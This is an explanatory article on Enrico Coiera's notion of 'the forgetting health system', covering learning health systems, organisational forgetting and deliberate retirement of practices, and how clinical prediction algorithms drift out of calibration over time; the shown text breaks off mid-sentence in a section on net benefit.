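# Enrico Coiera's "The forgetting health system": learning, forgetting and keeping clinical algorithms current

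## Learning health systems and Coiera's case that health care forgets, 2007 to 2015

A learning health system turns data from routine care into knowledge and feeds that knowledge back into care. Enrico Coiera, a physician and professor of medical informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney, thinks we instead have what he calls "the forgetting health system". He has written since at least 2011 about why health systems resist change, and in recent years about artificial intelligence in clinical care.

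Coiera argues that health systems lose lessons they need, and so repeat mistakes, but also hold on to practices that are no longer useful. Remembering more would help with the first problem but could easily make the second one worse.

### The idea of a learning health system

The American policy analyst Lynn Etheredge proposed an early version of the idea. In *A Rapid-Learning Health System*, Etheredge (2007) told a US advisory committee on health statistics that new treatments arrive much faster than evidence about how best to use them. Randomised trials, the usual source of such evidence, are slow and expensive, and they mostly enrol younger people with a single diagnosis and follow them briefly. The 85 million people on Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, hardly appeared in trial data. Most of what doctors could learn from treating tens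 of millions of patients a year was, he said, "now lost". He wanted to pool electronic health records into large research databases so that researchers could answer questions using existing records. The goal was to learn how best to use new technologies as fast as the health system produced them.

Parts of a learning health system were already running by 2007. The Institute of Medicine's *The Learning Healthcare System*, published that year, describes how the US veterans' health service pooled the records of patients with diabetes for research. The Institute, an advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, widened the idea in a 2013 definition, which *Charting progress in learning health systems* (Ellis, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses as its reference point. Under this definition, a system's science, data systems, incentives and working culture should all serve steady improvement.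 Good practice should be part of how staff deliver care, patients and families should take part, and treating people should produce new knowledge as a by-product. A hospital with an excellent database but no means of acting on it would not meet the definition.

Foley and Horwitz (2025), in *Learning Health Systems*, find the same cycle in the many versions of the idea that now exist: staff capture data from practice, analysts turn the data into knowledge, and the organisation puts the knowledge back into practice, which produces new data. One of their examples is MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics and can infect the blood. A hospital can try to clear it from the patients who carry it, or it can give everyone the same cleansing treatment without waiting for a test. A group of hospitals compared these policies in a randomised trial during routine care and found that treating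 everyone prevented more bloodstream infections. The trial took 18 months and cost less than $3 million, whereas a typical hospital working alone would have needed 64 years. The cycle is complete when hospitals adopt the better policy as routine and keep counting infections.

Little of this seems to have been built. In 2012 Etheredge said, in The ASCO Post's *Shortening the Learning Curve of the US Health Care System*, that the country had the researchers and fast computers but still lacked a national system of good research databases. More recent reviews are not much more encouraging. Of the 226 articles that Ellis, Fisher and colleagues collected from 2018 to 2023, 80 described a system at work in a real setting, and ten of those reported no data. Most projects are also small compared with the vision. *The Science of Learning Health Systems* (Ellis, Sarkies and colleagues, 2022) found 53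 studies of particular programmes, of which 37 dealt with one clinical area or patient group and four with a whole hospital system.

Evidence that the approach improves care is even weaker. Somerville, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Implementation strategies and outcome measures for advancing learning health systems* that it benefits patients, but 23 of their 35 sources were descriptive case studies with no stated method for collecting or analysing data, so I would not put much weight on that conclusion.

 

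In January 2026, Lane, McCrabb and colleagues reached a similar view in *Learning health system for implementation, scale-up, and sustainment*, calling fully operational systems "relatively rare". This evidence is mostly counts of publications, and a hospital may learn a good deal without writing it up. Still, after almost two decades, Foley and Horwitz could not name a nation, region or single provider that had fully realised the promise of a learning health system.

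### System inertia

Etheredge worried about evidence that nobody collected, while Coiera worried about evidence that people had but did not act on. Safety programmes struggle to make care safer, reorganisations achieve little, and recommendations pile up without being followed. People blame clinical culture, politics or the interests of industry, depending on their point of view. In *Why system inertia makes health reform so difficult*, Coiera (2011) suggested a more basic cause that he called system inertia, the tendency of a system to keep doing the same thing when circumstances have changed.

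Coiera's example at the level of the single patient is clinical inertia, where a clinician fails to start or step up a treatment that the patient's condition calls for. For example, a doctor sees a high blood pressure reading at one visit after another and leaves the dose alone. Researchers have documented this in diabetes, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats, and they first blamed the doctors. Coiera found it more convincing that inertia has multiple causes and that clinicians may be making the best decisions they can. If so, urging them to try harder will not help much.

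Coiera argues for a system-level cause partly on the grounds that quite different national systems show the same resistance. This is suggestive but not proof. Those systems also share professional traditions and suppliers, so the causes usually blamed for the resistance could be present in all of them.

Two years later he turned to remedies. Coiera (2013), in *Stasis and adaptation*, traced inertia to the growing complexity of human systems and explored three ways out:

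- Rely less on standards. A standard exists to limit variation, so it also limits adaptation, and Coiera thought that people's faith in standards had become "religious".
- Remove old structures and practices by design, to free resources for new ones. He called this apoptosis, after the programmed death of cells.
- Try market-based control, in which parts of a system compete for resources through something like prices and no central planner allocates them. He admitted that this one was controversial.

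He called it an open question whether any of them would work, alone or together.

### The 2015 post

Coiera (2015) made forgetting central in *The Forgetting Health System*, a short post on his textbook's website. He found the learning health system an exciting vision but objected to where its supporters were directing it. He argued that science already produces findings faster than health care can handle them, and that organisations have a greater need to learn how to deliver services, where variation, waste and harm persist. He defined a learning system as one in which the past shapes the future and "today's mistake is tomorrow's wisdom". In a forgetting system, the past is the future, because people quickly forget today's mistakes and repeat them tomorrow.

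Coiera's main example is large health IT projects. Usually a government starts one as a technology project, without defining a health problem for it to fix. The project runs late and over budget. Users find that the system does not do what its sponsors promised, so they invent workarounds, and sometimes the organisation removes it. Then different people start another project and make the same strategic mistakes in new ways. Coiera gives three possible reasons: nobody learns, people persuade themselves that this time is different, or they study the old failures but cannot draw a conclusion from them.

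Coiera names no projects and gives no count, so he is relying on readers to recognise the pattern. He also stretches the word "forgetting", since only the first case requires a lesson to have been lost. In the other two, the record may still exist but people dismiss it or fail to understand it, and better record-keeping would not help.

Coiera sets out three steps a health system needs in order to remember. Someone has to detect an event, since "you can't remember what you never saw", then record it and combine the record with others to reveal any pattern. Medicine does this fairly well for diagnosis and treatment, using tests and electronic records. For the running of services, Coiera wrote that we did not yet know which events to detect, and that little thought had gone into pooling measurements across organisations.

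The third step is in tension with his earlier attack on standards. Organisations can pool their data only if they define and exchange them in the same way, as Foley and Horwitz point out, and that requires standards. Coiera could reply that a standard for recording an event differs from a standard for doing the work, but he does not discuss this in the post.

A health system that is not yet a learning one need not be what Coiera calls "the opposite", because places can learn about some things and not others. Foley and Horwitz describe a unit at NYU Langone Health in New York, where Horwitz works, that ran randomised tests of more than a dozen changes in its first year, including letters to patients and telephone calls after discharge. These changes concern service delivery, where Coiera saw the least learning.

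### Memory in people and memory in walls

Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its staff's heads rather than in a database, and they take it with them when they leave. Coiera therefore concluded that high staff turnover is a good indicator of a forgetting system.

Coiera finds that other memories stay behind in processes and protocols, in buildings, and in the workarounds and notes that people add to their workspaces. These structural memories constantly shape work, whether or not anyone consults them. For example, a ward might organise its drug round around a paper chart, with the trolley, cupboard and handover times all arranged to suit it. If the hospital then replaces the chart with a computer but leaves these arrangements in place, nurses who have never seen the chart will still work to its timetable. As such arrangements accumulate, they create the inertia described in the 2011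 article.

Coiera argues that an organisation has to manage its memories. It should revise some, never lose others, and deliberately give up those that obstruct its present purpose, which he calls active forgetting. Management writers had drawn a similar distinction before him. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how forgetting can be accidental or deliberate, and helpful or harmful. Coiera adds that forgetting is a condition of learning in health care. An organisation may record and analyse its failures and still be unable to act on them, and he considers it a true learning system only if it can change. His post does not explain how to tell the memories an organisation should never lose from those that obstruct it.

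### Does knowledge leave with the staff?

Coiera gave no figures for his claim about turnover, but two economists had published figures four years earlier. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) studied ambulance crews in Mississippi, whose performance is unusually easy to measure. They used about 613,000 responses to injuries between 1991 and 2005 to build each paramedic's history, and analysed performance from 2001 onwards. They measured the time from the crew's alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send the nearest available ambulance, so experienced crews cannot choose the easier patients.

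They treated a firm's experience as a stock that leaks:

E(t) = λE(t−1) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the firm's stock of experience this quarter, q(t) is the number of recent runs, and λ is the share of the stock that remains from the previous quarter. A firm with a λ of 1 forgets nothing. David and Brachet estimated λ at 0.699, which means that about 24% of the experience a firm has at the start of a year remains at the end.

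Because the data identified individual paramedics, David and Brachet could then separate those who stayed from those who left. The retention rate for stayers was 0.771 a quarter, with the other 0.229 lost to skill decay. For leavers it was 0.369. The gap between the two rates, 0.402, is the extra loss when an experienced person leaves. After allowing for what newcomers bring, they attributed about 62% of forgetting to turnover and 38% to skill decay. When the two rates are compounded over a year, about 35% of a stayer's earlier experience still counts, compared with less than 2% of a leaver's.

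This is good support for the idea that organizations lose knowledge when staff leave, but it gives less support to Coiera's warning sign. When David and Brachet compared firms within the same contract area, they found almost no relation between hiring and leaving rates and performance. A firm that loses a veteran records the same turnover as one that loses a beginner, but it loses much more knowledge, so a manager who wanted to spot forgetting would need to know who was leaving.

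The effect on patients is also uncertain. A paramedic with 50% more experience delivered patients about 40 seconds sooner, but Mississippi did not collect the data needed to link ambulance runs to deaths or recoveries. Knowing the fast route to a hospital is also a personal skill, whereas the lessons of a failed IT project are scattered among managers, suppliers and clinicians. David and Brachet warn against applying their results to work that people produce jointly.

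Estimates from other industries vary widely. David and Brachet cite yearly survival rates of about 60% for an aircraft manufacturer, 35% for the Liberty cargo ships of the Second World War and 5% for pizza franchises. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, reports an earlier estimate of 3.2% for the Liberty ship programme. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, described a study suggesting that forgetting costs firms less than economists had thought. The Mississippi figures therefore describe one service and can't be taken as a rate for hospitals.

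### Clinical algorithms

A clinical algorithm is software that turns patient data into a prediction, classification or recommendation for care. Some algorithms follow rules that experts wrote. Others learn from past records. Developers supply earlier patients' data and outcomes, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as it can. The hospital then runs the result on new patients. This is one way of putting knowledge back into practice, but it works only as long as the new patients and their records resemble the old ones. Drift, which is change over time in patients, practice or records, can reduce that resemblance. One could call such an algorithm a structural memory in Coiera's sense, but that is an inference, since his 2015 post is about organisations and he does not discuss ageing software in it.

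## The 2017 paper: what to record and what to retire

In 2017 Coiera returned to the theme of his post in a peer-reviewed article, also called "The forgetting health system", in the journal *Learning Health Systems*. The article is about how organisations deliver care, so applying it to clinical algorithms is an inference.

Coiera again complains that health systems lose lessons and keep old practices too long, and this time he proposes a remedy for each. He says a learning health system has to record more about how its services run and decommission (withdraw in a planned way) whatever is obsolete.

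### Three kinds of data

An electronic health record mostly contains what staff wrote about a patient, and much less about how the service ran. In his post, Coiera pointed out that most entries are reconstructed from memory after the event. In the 2017 article he asks for three further kinds of data. None of the examples below are Coiera's, and all are made up for illustration except the research by Furniss, which is real.

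Process metrics come from digital systems that a hospital already runs. For instance, a laboratory's computer logs when a blood sample arrives and when the result goes out. An analyst can use these times to find the hours when results are slow, without ward staff having to fill in a form.

Human-level metrics describe workflow and clinicians' behaviour. In an Arizona State University thesis, Furniss studied how clinicians use electronic records for routine tasks and found so much variation that some sequences of steps appeared for only one patient case. The variation was related to the clinician's experience, the complexity of the case, and how little the software helped people find and combine information. The finished record would not show this variation, since two clinicians can leave the same entry after very different amounts of searching.

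Multivariate process patterns combine many measures to identify what Coiera calls service "syndromes". In medicine, a syndrome is a group of signs that tend to occur together, and doctors can often recognise one before they know its cause. A hospital might find that discharges are getting later, more patients are on the wrong ward and more agency nurses are on shift. Each change could be too small to worry anyone, but together they might show that the hospital is about to run out of beds.

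Syndromes are also the easiest of the three to get wrong. A hospital that tracks 50 measures has 1,225 possible pairs. Even if no two measures were related, a test with the usual 5% error rate would wrongly flag about 61 pairs as related. Analysts would need to check a supposed syndrome against new data, preferably from other hospitals, before anyone acted on it.

### Why old practices get in the way

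Coiera's case for retiring things depends on a link between complexity and inertia that he described in his 2011 article. Clinicians have limited time, and when they cannot do everything, they settle for a solution that is good enough on several goals at once. Coiera concluded that if the number of standards keeps growing while staff and money stay scarce, the share that people comply with will eventually approach zero. For example, a nurse with an hour for five-minute checks can do all of them if there are 12, half if there are 24, and a tenth if there are 120.

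This assumes that every standard adds work, but a standard that replaces a slower one saves time. Coiera proposes saving time deliberately by retiring old standards before new ones arrive.

He took the rest of the argument from models in physics and biology. Applied to hospitals, these models can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is one way of organising a hospital, and the height of the ground is how well that arrangement works. A hospital can improve in small steps until it reaches the top of a hill. After that, every small step makes things worse, and managers would have to accept a period of poorer performance to reach a higher hill nearby. In computer models, the hills get lower as the parts of a system depend more on each other, because a change that helps one part is more likely to harm another. If hospitals behave like this, removing parts should make better arrangements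 possible.

Coiera found few studies of inertia in health services. One analysis of US hospitals found that successful adaptation was rare and that inertia increased with a hospital's age, which fits his account. But he also reports that hospitals with a broad range of services seem to adapt more easily than specialised ones, although one would expect a broader range to make a hospital more complex. He attributes this to the difficulty of adding or removing a service that is a major part of what the organisation does. Another possibility is that the number of parts matters less than how tightly they depend on each other. In that case, retiring a practice that nothing else depends on would save some time but do little to reduce inertia.

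Coiera gives two main reasons why practices accumulate. The first is chance, as breakdowns, staff changes and workarounds gradually become local custom. The second is deliberate choice. Organisations may reward managers for introducing new processes but not for dismantling old ones, and people who have invested in a process have a reason to defend it.

### Apoptosis as a design

*Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* contrasts apoptosis, or programmed cell death, with unregulated death, in which a stress such as starvation or a toxin overwhelms the cell. In apoptosis, the cell digests itself with enzymes called caspases and breaks up into small bodies, which prevents an immune reaction. Apoptosis can start through a pathway inside the cell or one that responds to outside signals.

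A cell's fate also depends on how badly it is damaged. *Apoptosis* (2000), an article in the journal *Anaesthesia*, explains that a slightly injured cell may recover, while a more badly injured one dies and its neighbours recycle it. If an injury overwhelms many cells, they die by necrosis instead, and inflammation follows.

Coiera proposes that each element of a health service should be able to detect the end of its useful life and should contain the means to organise its own closure. At present, he says, decommissioning starts outside the service and comes from the top down. In 2011 he had written that designers should plan for apoptosis when they create a process, and choose indicators that will show when it is becoming obsolete. He wanted clear retirement rules for paper forms and software, because old computer systems use up scarce resources and any new system has to work with them.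 He was writing about outdated information systems, not clinical algorithms whose predictions get worse.

Coiera saw a hint of this approach in care bundles, which are sets of clinical actions that staff must carry out together. Bundles have improved care for patients with sepsis and patients on ventilators. He suggested that they might work partly because they first stop enough existing activity to free up staff, but he did not test this.

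A ward checklist shows what the full design might involve. This example is invented. Suppose a hospital changes its prescribing software and some patients' drug allergies fail to carry over. The ward introduces a paper checklist, on which a nurse confirms each new patient's allergies before the first dose. The checklist would come with:

- **A stated purpose:** to catch allergies that are missing from the new software.
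- **A usage measure:** how many checklists nurses complete, and how many of them lead to a correction.
- **An expiry test:** six months in a row without a correction.
- **A shutdown procedure:** the ward manager suspends the checklist for a trial period and looks for missed allergies. If there are none, she removes the form from the admission pack and from staff training, and files a note explaining why it existed.

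This is attractive because the hospital decided at the start how the checklist would end, so nobody has to campaign against it later.

The expiry test is weaker than it looks. If the ward admits 200 patients a month, six months gives 1,200 checklists. Under a common statistical rule, an event that has not happened in n trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/n. Here that is 1 in 400, or one missed allergy every two months. Pooling results from twenty similar wards would give 24,000 checklists and lower the figure to 1 in 8,000. Safely retiring a safeguard therefore depends on the shared measurement Coiera asks for, because one ward will rarely have enough data to show that the safeguard is useless.

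More data of the same kind would not always show whether the checklist is useful. Doctors might take more care when they enter allergies because they know a nurse will check, so a checklist that finds no errors could be either useless or very effective. The only way to tell is to stop using it somewhere and see whether errors increase, which is why the shutdown procedure begins with a trial.

### What happens when the NHS closes services

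Many more people will fight to keep a hospital unit than a checklist. In *Is the end in sight?*, Williams, Harlock and colleagues (2021) followed three attempts at decommissioning in the English National Health Service between 2014 and 2016. One was a national reorganisation of children's burn care, which involved downgrading some hospital services. Another was a large reorganisation of primary and acute care, and the third was the removal of a small service that supported people dying at home. The researchers interviewed people involved in each project, with a second round about a year later. They also studied documents and, in the two reorganisations, observed meetings.

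In each case, an unelected public body responsible for budgets and services began the process. This fits Coiera's description of decommissioning as coming from above.

The researchers classified the reasons for closure using a 1970s scheme by Levine, who studied cutbacks in public organisations. Under this scheme, a service may close because the need for it has shrunk, money is short, the organisation is politically weak, or the organisation's performance has declined. An expiry test of Coiera's kind could detect a fall in need or performance. But Williams and colleagues found that a service had to be politically vulnerable before anyone could close it, and that its vulnerability depended partly on the scale of the change and on support from higher levels of the system. So a service could stay open even after an expiry test had correctly shown that it was obsolete.

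Better evidence may not settle the matter either. Earlier research they review shows that people often dispute the real reason for a closure, and that critics suspect that claims of falling need hide a wish to save money. Critics could easily suspect the same of an expiry test, especially if the people who wrote it also control the budget.

Three cases, deliberately chosen to differ from each other, cannot show how often politics overrides evidence. They do suggest that Coiera's design would work better for forms, checklists and minor procedures than for whole services, because larger changes affect more people who have the power to block them. It might also help to agree on the expiry test at the start, before anyone's job depends on the service, but this is a guess because all three cases concerned services that were already running.

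### Can people unlearn a practice?

Staff can keep following an old practice after the hospital has officially retired it. Writers on organisations call giving up the old practice "unlearning". *Unlearning in health care* (2004) concluded that researchers knew a reasonable amount about how learning happens but very little about how unlearning does.

One objection is that psychology gives the idea little support, at least if unlearning means erasing what one knows. Memory researchers have argued that when new information supersedes old, the old becomes harder to recall but stays in memory at nearly full strength. People can still recognise it. A doctor who has "unlearned" an old dose might therefore go back to it after seeing it on a leftover chart.

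Coiera's proposal does not require erasure, though. *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations* defines forgetting as no longer being able to recall something one used to recall, and treats it as a way of adapting. The past never repeats itself exactly, so a perfect copy of every experience would have little value, and a less detailed memory can make it easier to draw conclusions and notice causes. On this account, an organisation that wants to establish a new routine should eliminate the retrieval cues that bring the old one to mind.

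On a ward, these cues might include the old form, the layout of the drug trolley and the order of the boxes on a screen. Coiera calls much the same things structural memories. A manager can remove them without changing what anyone knows, which is a more realistic aim than literal unlearning.

*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* reports that people who are explicitly told that some information is obsolete can concentrate on learning and keeping other information. The article suggests that doctors could benefit from not recalling outdated standards. But experiments of this kind typically use material that people have only just learned, such as lists of words. A doctor who has prescribed the same way for twenty years has a much stronger habit to overcome, so the result may not carry over well.

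If this account is right, the shutdown procedure needs to include removing any blank copies of the checklist from the nurses' station, as well as withdrawing it from the admission pack.

### Who sets the expiry test?

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a practice expires, and data alone cannot determine it. If each checklist in the example takes three minutes, the ward's nurses spend ten hours a month on them. Suppose the checklists prevent one serious allergic reaction a year. Whether that is worth 120 hours of nursing depends on what else the nurses would do with the time and how much weight the hospital gives to a rare but serious harm.

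The people who created the checklist understand its purpose best, but they have a stake in keeping it. The nurses who fill it in bear the burden and may be too eager to drop it. An outside body might be more neutral, but the decision would again be imposed from above. Coiera's biological model does not show which group should decide, because cells respond to outside signals as well as to their own condition, as he noted in 2011. In his 2017 article, he describes "quasi-autonomous mechanisms" that work alongside people, sensors and analytics. The main difference from ordinary decommissioning therefore seems to be timing, since someone with authority still has to write the rule, but does so in advance.

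Under these rules, a hospital with a thousand forms would need a thousand measures and people to read them, which would add to the complexity that Coiera wants to reduce. It would take less work to give most forms a fixed end date, after which they lapse unless someone asks to renew them. This is cruder, but it requires those who want to keep a form to argue for it.

Any rule for retiring things will sometimes keep something useless or remove something needed. The body also makes mistakes in both directions. *Apoptosis* associates too little cell death with cancer and autoimmune disease, and too much with stroke and ischaemic heart disease. Hospital staff notice a pointless form every day, but they may not notice that a safeguard has gone until a patient comes to harm. This is a reason to set a much stricter test for retiring safeguards than for retiring routine paperwork.

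A retired checklist, unlike a dead cell, can be brought back if somebody kept the form and a note of what it was for. Without that note, active forgetting becomes the kind of loss Coiera complained about at the start. Reorganisations carry the same risk on a larger scale. Dissolving NHS England and merging it with the government's health department are meant to streamline the system, but staff who leave may take with them the knowledge of which earlier reforms failed.

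The design is also much easier to apply to new practices than to old ones. Coiera warned in 2011 that "apoptosis is not excision", and that removing processes after the fact, without rules, was likely to have many unpleasant consequences. Yet most of what a hospital would now like to retire was introduced without an expiry test, and often without a stated purpose. Managers could write rules for these practices one at a time, but they would first have to find out what each practice was for and what now depends on it. The people who knew may have left.

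## How clinical algorithms go out of date

An algorithm trained on old records can keep running unchanged after the hospital has changed, much like an old ward routine. After his 2017 article, Coiera took up this problem in *The Last Mile* (2019), which divides the development of a clinical algorithm into three stages. Developers gather data in the first mile, build and test the algorithm in the middle mile, and connect it to real care in the last. He thought too much research stopped at the middle mile.

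Once an algorithm is in use, seasonal illness, population changes and outbreaks can make new patients differ from those in the training data. Coiera concluded that algorithms may need recalibrating, periodically or continuously, and that someone will have to watch for shifts that require it.

Coiera's second reason is closer to his older work on inertia. A hospital is a network of people, processes and technologies, and a new tool has to fit into it. The network keeps changing, possibly because of the tool itself, so the fit can get worse even if the tool and the patients stay the same. He also noted that the more an algorithm improves outcomes, "the faster its performance may appear to degrade".

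"The cognitive health system", which Coiera published in *The Lancet* in January 2020, cites his 2017 article and links learning to obsolescence more directly. PCHSS's *What if the Health System Could Think?*, a summary from an Australian research centre where Coiera is an investigator, quotes his warning that quicker shifts to new best practice "also mean faster obsolescence of past practices". Hospitals could be left with unwanted stocks of medicines, and professionals with skills no longer in demand. People under pressure to adopt new practices quickly might also skip the usual safety checks.

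That passage is about practices going out of date. But an algorithm trained on records of those practices would presumably become outdated with them, so a learning health system that worked well might make its own algorithms outdated faster. This last step is an inference, not something Coiera wrote.

### What can change

Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, set out the view of an expert group convened by the UK medicines and devices regulator. They write X for the inputs to an algorithm, such as age and blood results, and y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, P(y) is how often the outcome occurs, and P(y|X) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. Each of these can drift:

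- **Inputs, P(X).** A software update to a mammography machine subtly altered its images. An unchanged algorithm then recalled three times as many women for further tests.
- **Outcome frequency, P(y).** The COVID-19 pandemic raised the rate of pneumonia, so algorithms that had learned from earlier years met far more of it than before.
- **The relation between them, P(y|X).** Experts revise the blood sugar level at which doctors diagnose diabetes. A patient with the same result as last year now has a different diagnosis.

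The three are not independent, because the overall frequency of an outcome follows from the other two:

P(y) = Σ P(y|x) P(x), summed over every kind of patient x

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are young, with a 10% risk of some complication, and half are old, with a 30% risk. The overall rate is 20%. If the share of old patients rises to three quarters, the rate rises to 25%, but an algorithm that learned the two risks correctly still predicts the right risk for both groups. If the mix of patients stays the same but better care halves both risks, the rate falls to 10% and the algorithm predicts twice the true risk for every patient. A change in the outcome rate is therefore a reason to check the algorithm, but it doesn't by itself show that the predictions are wrong.

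Real cases don't fit these types of drift neatly. After the mammography update, the same breast produced different pixels, so both the inputs and their relation to cancer changed. Rotalinti and colleagues also count a manufacturer's decision to move the alert threshold as drift in P(y|X), although this changes nothing about the patients. The labels are useful for thinking about causes, but a hospital usually can't identify the type of drift from the drop in an algorithm's performance.

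### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Whether an algorithm seems to have aged depends on which aspect of its performance is measured. Discrimination is how well the algorithm ranks patients who will have an event above those who will not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (also called AUROC or c-statistic), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

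Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. AUC depends only on how an algorithm ranks patients, so halving everyone's predicted risk would ruin calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. Poor calibration matters when staff act on the predicted risk itself. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the algorithm overestimates risk, many men will have a biopsy they do not need.

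Two measures of calibration come up repeatedly. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events that occurred divided by the number the algorithm predicted, so a value below 1 means the algorithm predicted too many. The calibration slope describes the spread of the predictions. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, as when an algorithm gives a group of patients a risk of nearly 100% but only 75% of them have the event.

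### When success looks like decay

Both measures can get worse because the algorithm is working as intended. Suppose an algorithm gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk each, so 200 events are expected. Staff see the predictions and treat the patients, and only 120 events happen. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.6, which looks like serious overestimation even though 20% was the correct risk without treatment.

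Effective treatment can also lower an algorithm's measured ability to rank patients by risk. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts a 10% risk for 500 patients and a 30% risk for another 500. Without treatment, there would be 200 events and the AUC would be 0.66. If staff treat only the high-risk group and halve its risk, 75 people avoid the event, but the AUC drops to 0.56 because the groups' event rates are now 10% and 15%. An analyst who saw only the figures might conclude that the algorithm had become nearly useless.

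Coiera took this point from a 2019 article by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, who called such algorithms "victims of their own success". Van Calster and colleagues explain that it is hard to correct for because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. The ward checklist that finds no errors poses the same difficulty. If the rate fell because of treatment, recalibrating the algorithm to the lower rate can do harm.

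In a simulation described in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), researchers found that algorithms in use may impair one another as well as themselves. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to model the prediction of death and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in the first five days of intensive care. For example, if doctors respond to a kidney alert by changing a patient's fluids and drugs, they also change the blood results used by a mortality algorithm.

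None of this shows how much of the decay in real hospitals is only apparent. Most of the studies below either test algorithms on stored records or lack data on how staff responded, so they cannot separate real decay from apparent decay.

### What the older studies found

The calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, worsened while its ranking of patients by risk held up. Van Calster and colleagues report results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.73. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and deaths had fallen to 2.8%, a ratio of 0.37. Surgeons were operating on older patients, whom the score rated as riskier, while surgery and aftercare were improving. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with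 no steady decline, so anyone who checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, asked whether the type of algorithm affects how models go out of date. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but came to overestimate that risk. The error grew over time in the regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which combines many decision trees.

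The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, which accounted for much of the overestimation. Davis (2017) studied the same hospitals in a thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, and found that models of death within 30 days also drifted, partly because the mix of patients changed. Again, some methods resisted drift better than others.

A 2021 review by Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, is decent evidence that calibration usually worsens before discrimination. It found 15 studies of clinical algorithms over time. Calibration had worsened in all 11 studies that checked it, and discrimination in three of the 12 that checked it. The review is poor evidence of how many algorithms decay, because it included only studies that had tried to fix drift, and researchers are unlikely to try this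 with an algorithm that still performs well.

Algorithms that predict what doctors will do appear to go out of date much faster than those that predict what will happen to patients. In *Decaying relevance of clinical data towards future decisions in data-driven inpatient clinical order sets* (2017), Chen and colleagues trained a program to suggest the tests and drugs that doctors order for newly admitted patients. One month of data from 2012 predicted orders in 2013 better than twelve months of data from 2009. Adding older data helped only when the researchers gave it less weight the older it was, halving the weight about every four months. The older data still predicted orders better than the hospital's hand-written order sets did.

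### Changes in the records

More recent work attributes more of the problem to how hospitals record care. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro (2025) used 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. For each year, the study trained a separate set of models to predict death in hospital, then tested them on all twelve years. During this period, American hospitals switched from ICD-9, a system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes, to ICD-10, which has about 68,000.

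Models did best on years that used the same coding system as their training data and worse on years that used the other system. The share of patients who died stayed stable, but the frequency of the codes and their relation to death changed, even after the study grouped old and new codes into common chapters. The algorithm could therefore receive different inputs for patients with the same illness.

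The dates in this database are approximate, which may make the break look sharper than it was, though the conclusions held when the study used three-year periods. A bigger concern is that much of the evidence that algorithms lose discrimination, the ability to rank patients, comes from one hospital. The data in this study, and in all three studies in which Guo and colleagues found such a loss, come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

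*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracks four systems in use at a large health care organisation over 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the algorithms or their alert thresholds.

| What the system predicts | AUC before deployment | AUC from month 6 | Calibration slope before deployment | Calibration slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
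| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the AUCs of the intensive care and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. The scan-based system lost more ranking ability (AUC) than the others but less calibration.

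Kopanitsa also compared possible causes and found that calibration got worse when more of the expected inputs were missing or late at the time of prediction. Changes in patients' demographics had little to do with it. This makes sense for a system that reads recent vital signs. If nurses start entering them an hour later, the algorithm has less data to work from, even though the patients are no different. The finding is also consistent with Coiera's point in 2019 that a tool's fit with its surroundings can deteriorate.

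The two systems with the steepest fall in slope were also the two that prompted ward staff to act, as one would expect if some of the decay came from staff preventing the predicted events. However, the outcome rate hardly changed for either system (between 8.7% and 9.1% for intensive care, and between 6.4% and 7.0% for sepsis), so prevented events probably explain little of the decay unless patients were also getting sicker. The study has one author, covers one organisation and does not name the systems, so other researchers will find it difficult to check.

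### Does the decay matter for care?

Algorithms do not always decay enough to affect decisions. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues studied models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury, using about 370,000 cases from two German hospitals. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. The AUCs did not differ significantly between years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, mostly at one of the hospitals, but not for kidney injury.

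To find out whether this mattered, they calculated each model's net benefit, which credits it for the cases it catches and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

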